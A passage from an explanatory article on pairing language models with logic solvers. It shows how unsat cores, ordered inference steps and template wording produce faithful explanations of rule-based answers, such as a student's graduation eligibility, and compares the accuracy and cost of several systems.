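# ... the same for premises 2 to 6 ...
s.assert_and_track(Not(MayGraduate(lan)), "not_goal")
s.check()        # unsat
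s.unsat_core()   # for example: p1, p2, p3, p4, p5, not_goal
```

The program then shrinks the core by deletion, which for Lan can leave {1, 2, 4, 5}. It also confirms that the six premises are consistent. *ProofPulse* (2026) uses the same deletion method in a tool that shows which parts of a program's specification a proof covers.

The core has no order, so the program next has to find the steps:

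1. Start with the facts in the core, premises 4 and 5.
2. Find a rule in the core whose condition the known statements satisfy. Premise 1 qualifies.
3. Record the rule's result as a step, with the rule and the statements it used as support: "Lan passes the course, from 1, 4 and 5".
4. Repeat until the goal appears. Premise 2 now gives "Lan may graduate".
5. Work back from the goal and drop any step that doesn't lead to it.

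A template then puts the steps into words. Each predicate has a glossary entry, such as "passed the lab exam" for PassesLab, and each step follows a pattern like "[facts], so [result] ([rule])". The output is "Lan passed the lab exam (4) and submitted the report (5), so Lan passes the course (1). Lan passes the course, so Lan may graduate (2)." The numbers and the order of the steps come from the inference, not from a language model.

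*crush* (2026) connects solvers to the proof assistant Lean and can produce a proof in two ways. It can map the premises in the solver's core back to named hypotheses and search for a new proof from them, or it can translate the solver's own inference steps. In both cases, Lean's kernel, the small program that checks every proof, must accept the result.

If the system creates a new derivation for the explanation, the printed proof may use premises 1 and 2 even though the solver used premise 3 in its first run. The system can still make the explanation true to its decision by releasing the answer "Yes" only after the new derivation has reached the goal, so that the answer depends on the proof the student sees.

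A solver also helps in the case of Minh, who passed the course through transferred credits. The solver can use every formula for every student, so if premise 2 is in the list and Minh's pass is recorded as a fact, it will conclude that Minh may graduate. A reader who predicts this from Lan's explanation will be right. A language model that gave the same explanation for Lan might have relied only on premise 3.

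The simple ordering procedure works for rules of the form "if these facts hold, then this one does". Statements with "or" can require a proof by cases. *Explaining Hitori Puzzles* (2025), which produces explanations for a number puzzle, points out that if a solver reaches a contradiction without trying alternatives, there is a proof by unit resolution, in which each step rules out one option of an "or" statement. These proofs are easy to turn into a list of steps. If the solver had to try alternatives, the explanation needs a passage for each case.

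### Wording the trace by template

*ABDA-NL* (Bowers, Caminada and colleagues, 2026) presents a larger system of this kind, a web tool for arguments with exceptions. Its best-developed example is *Popov v. Hayashi*, a legal dispute over who owned a baseball. Some of the rules in this example allow exceptions. Under one rule, if Popov testified that he had full control of the ball, then normally he did. Another rule makes an exception to this one because the testimony was inconsistent. An engine builds every argument and counterargument and marks each conclusion as accepted, rejected or undecided.

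The explanation is structured as a debate, with an argument for the conclusion followed by the counterarguments and the replies to each. Templates produce all the text from the engine's results and a glossary, so users can read explanations and edit rules without a language model.

The tool can optionally use a language model to answer questions about the case and to translate new rules from plain English. A program checks that every quotation in an answer occurs in the source passage. The user sees each proposed rule as both a sentence and a formula before accepting it.

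Rules with exceptions suit university regulations, but they complicate citation. In ordinary logic, premises 1, 2, 4 and 5 are enough to establish the conclusion, whatever other premises are listed. When rules can have exceptions, a new rule about unpaid fees could defeat the conclusion, so a complete explanation has to cover the objections as well as the support. Testing whether the cited premises alone establish the conclusion is then no longer adequate.

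Templates can make translation errors visible, although the prose they produce is stiff. Suppose a translator writes "or" instead of "and" in premise 1. If the system explains Lan's case by printing the original sentence next to the premise number, the explanation hides the error. If it generates the sentence from the formula, the student reads that whoever passes the lab exam *or* submits the report passes the course, and can see that this isn't the rule. The glossary can contain mistakes too, but Lan's problem has only six predicates, and one careful review covers every later explanation.

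### Where the guarantee stops

Wrong translations are the most serious limit, because the solver will prove things about whatever formulas it receives. *Formal Reasoning for Intelligent QA Systems* (Bui, Hua and colleagues, 2025) unintentionally includes an example. Experts modelled the procedures of a university, HCMUT, by hand as a system of states, such as "Year 2", and transitions between them. A language model translates a student's question into a query, a program searches the possible paths, and a language model words the result. One sample question is whether a student can reach Year 3 within three semesters, but the query printed beside it is for whether a student can have *graduated* within three semesters. The program correctly finds no such path, but the resulting "No" doesn't answer the question about Year 3.

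Canoğlu and Qara's tests of whole-problem translation indicate how often this kind of error leads to a wrong proof. When the prover proved a statement true, the dataset's label agreed in 100% of cases on ProofWriter, 90.7% on FOLIO and 82.0% on the hard ProverQA problems. Some of the disagreements on FOLIO may be labeling errors. More often, a bad translation prevents a proof. In an example from *LINC*, the premises were that a person who reads a book gains knowledge and that Harry read *Walden*. The prover returned Uncertain because no formula stated that Harry is a person.

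Someone can check for a wrong translation by comparing the formulas with the sentences. For a True answer about Lan, the core reduces this work to the formulas for premises 1, 2, 4 and 5, the conclusion and any background assumptions. An Uncertain answer requires checking every formula. Agreement among several translations is weaker evidence that they are correct. Five translations that all garble premise 1 can still agree on "Yes", because premise 3 proves it.

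A model may also give the solver premises that aren't on the list. In an example from Ganguly and colleagues, a model added the assumption that rabbits and turtles are separate categories, which made the conclusion look proved. When the solver rejected both the conclusion and its negation, their trained model tested the premises alone, found that its own additions had caused a contradiction, and correctly answered Uncertain. An extra assumption that causes no contradiction is harder to detect, but running the sufficiency test on the numbered premises alone will expose it, because the proof fails without the addition.

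Even a correct proof may not be one that a person would give. A solver looks for a contradiction, so a literal transcript of its proof for Lan might begin, "Suppose Lan may not graduate. Then Lan does not pass the course (2)." *Explaining Hitori Puzzles* notes that the usual proof formats suit programs that check proofs rather than people who read them. The proof will differ from a reference explanation, but that difference isn't an error. The sufficiency and necessity tests confirm that the citation is sound, but only a reader can judge whether the explanation is clear.

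Many systems have a language model reword the result, and the reworded explanation can stop matching the inference. *Symbolic-Neural Soft-Logic Reasoning* (2026), for instance, turns formal chains into short natural-language ones. A rewording of Lan's proof could move "submitted the report" to the second sentence and recreate the earlier faulty step. A checker can detect this by splitting the final text into steps and comparing each step's claim and citations with the trace, or by running the step test on the final text. It would miss the error if it checked only that the answer and the list of numbers were unchanged.

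A language model may generate the premise numbers after the solver has finished, as in CoTu's competition system. The sufficiency and necessity tests detect numbers that don't support the answer, but they don't show whether a valid list came from the proof. The system should therefore also store the solver's core. If the model's list differs from the core, it didn't come from that proof, even if both lists are valid.

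If a system falls back on a path that skips the solver, no test of the explanation's text can reliably reveal it, because a language model can write an explanation that looks exactly like a worded proof. Logic-LM falls back on ordinary step-by-step reasoning when its formulas don't run. On AR-LSAT, its accuracy with GPT-4 was 43.0% with the fallback and 19.6% without, so more than half of its correct answers came from reasoning without the solver. On FOLIO, the published rates imply that nearly one in five of its correct answers did. A system can make the fallback visible by logging the path for every answer and showing the student whether a solver derived it. CoTu's fallback also supplied some of its first-round answers, so even a good system may need a fallback.

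### What it costs

Canoğlu and Qara reran the older systems with the five models they used for their own system. The table gives average accuracy. In "one translation", a model translates the whole problem once and Prover9 decides the answer. "Steps checked" is Canoğlu and Qara's system.

| Dataset | Reasoning in words | Logic-LM | LINC | One translation | Steps checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
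| FOLIO | 80.9% | 83.1% | 78.0% | 77.5% | 88.4% |
| ProofWriter | 87.0% | 81.6% | 96.4% | 97.2% | 96.8% |
| ProverQA, hard | 65.0% | 73.9% | 64.8% | 71.5% | 78.8% |

Accuracy was the main argument for adding a solver in 2023, but that argument is now weaker. On FOLIO's natural sentences, LINC and the single translation do worse than models that reason in words. On AR-LSAT, Ni and colleagues found that the open model Kimi K2.5 scored 95.7% in words and 95.4% with Draft-and-Prune. For models this strong, the better reason to use a solver is that it produces a proof that someone can check. The most accurate system in the table gives up part of this benefit because it returns the model's True and False answers without requiring a proof.

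The share of problems that fail to translate depends mostly on the text. With GPT-4, Logic-LM's formulas ran for 99.0% of ProofWriter questions, 79.9% of FOLIO questions and 32.6% of AR-LSAT questions. Letting the model repair its errors raised the FOLIO figure to 85.8%, but accuracy among the formulas that ran fell from 80.4% to 79.9%. Ni and colleagues found a larger drop on AR-LSAT with GPT-4o. Allowing three repairs instead of two made slightly more programs run, but accuracy fell from 45.7% to 36.5%. A formula that runs after many repairs may no longer match the meaning of the sentence. Newer models fail less often. With DeepSeek-R1 and ten attempts per question, Draft-and-Prune found a usable translation for 99.5% of the AR-LSAT questions.

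Repeated attempts take a lot of computation. Twenty attempts with GPT-4o used about 125,000 tokens (word fragments) per AR-LSAT question, roughly three times as many as 20 attempts at reasoning in words. Accuracy was 78.0%, compared with 38.4% for the attempts in words. Five attempts reached 64.0% with a quarter of the tokens. Canoğlu and Qara's method needs a translation and a prover call for every step, so longer explanations take more computation.

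Tran and colleagues timed CoTu on regulation questions, which are close to Lan's. On one high-end graphics processor, it took an average of 32.5 seconds per question in the first round, 12.1 in the second and 18.0 in the final. Deduction probably accounts for very little of that time. In Ni and colleagues' AR-LSAT runs with GPT-4o, only one of 4,600 solver programs exceeded the 30-second limit, and the engine behind ABDA-NL recomputes all 77 arguments in the baseball case in milliseconds.

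Translation is the slow and error-prone step, but most of it can be done before a student asks a question. A university's rules rarely change, so staff can translate them once, have someone check the formulas, and store them, much as Bui and colleagues did with their model of procedures. For each new question, the system then has to translate only the question and the student's facts, which are short enough to show to the student for confirmation.
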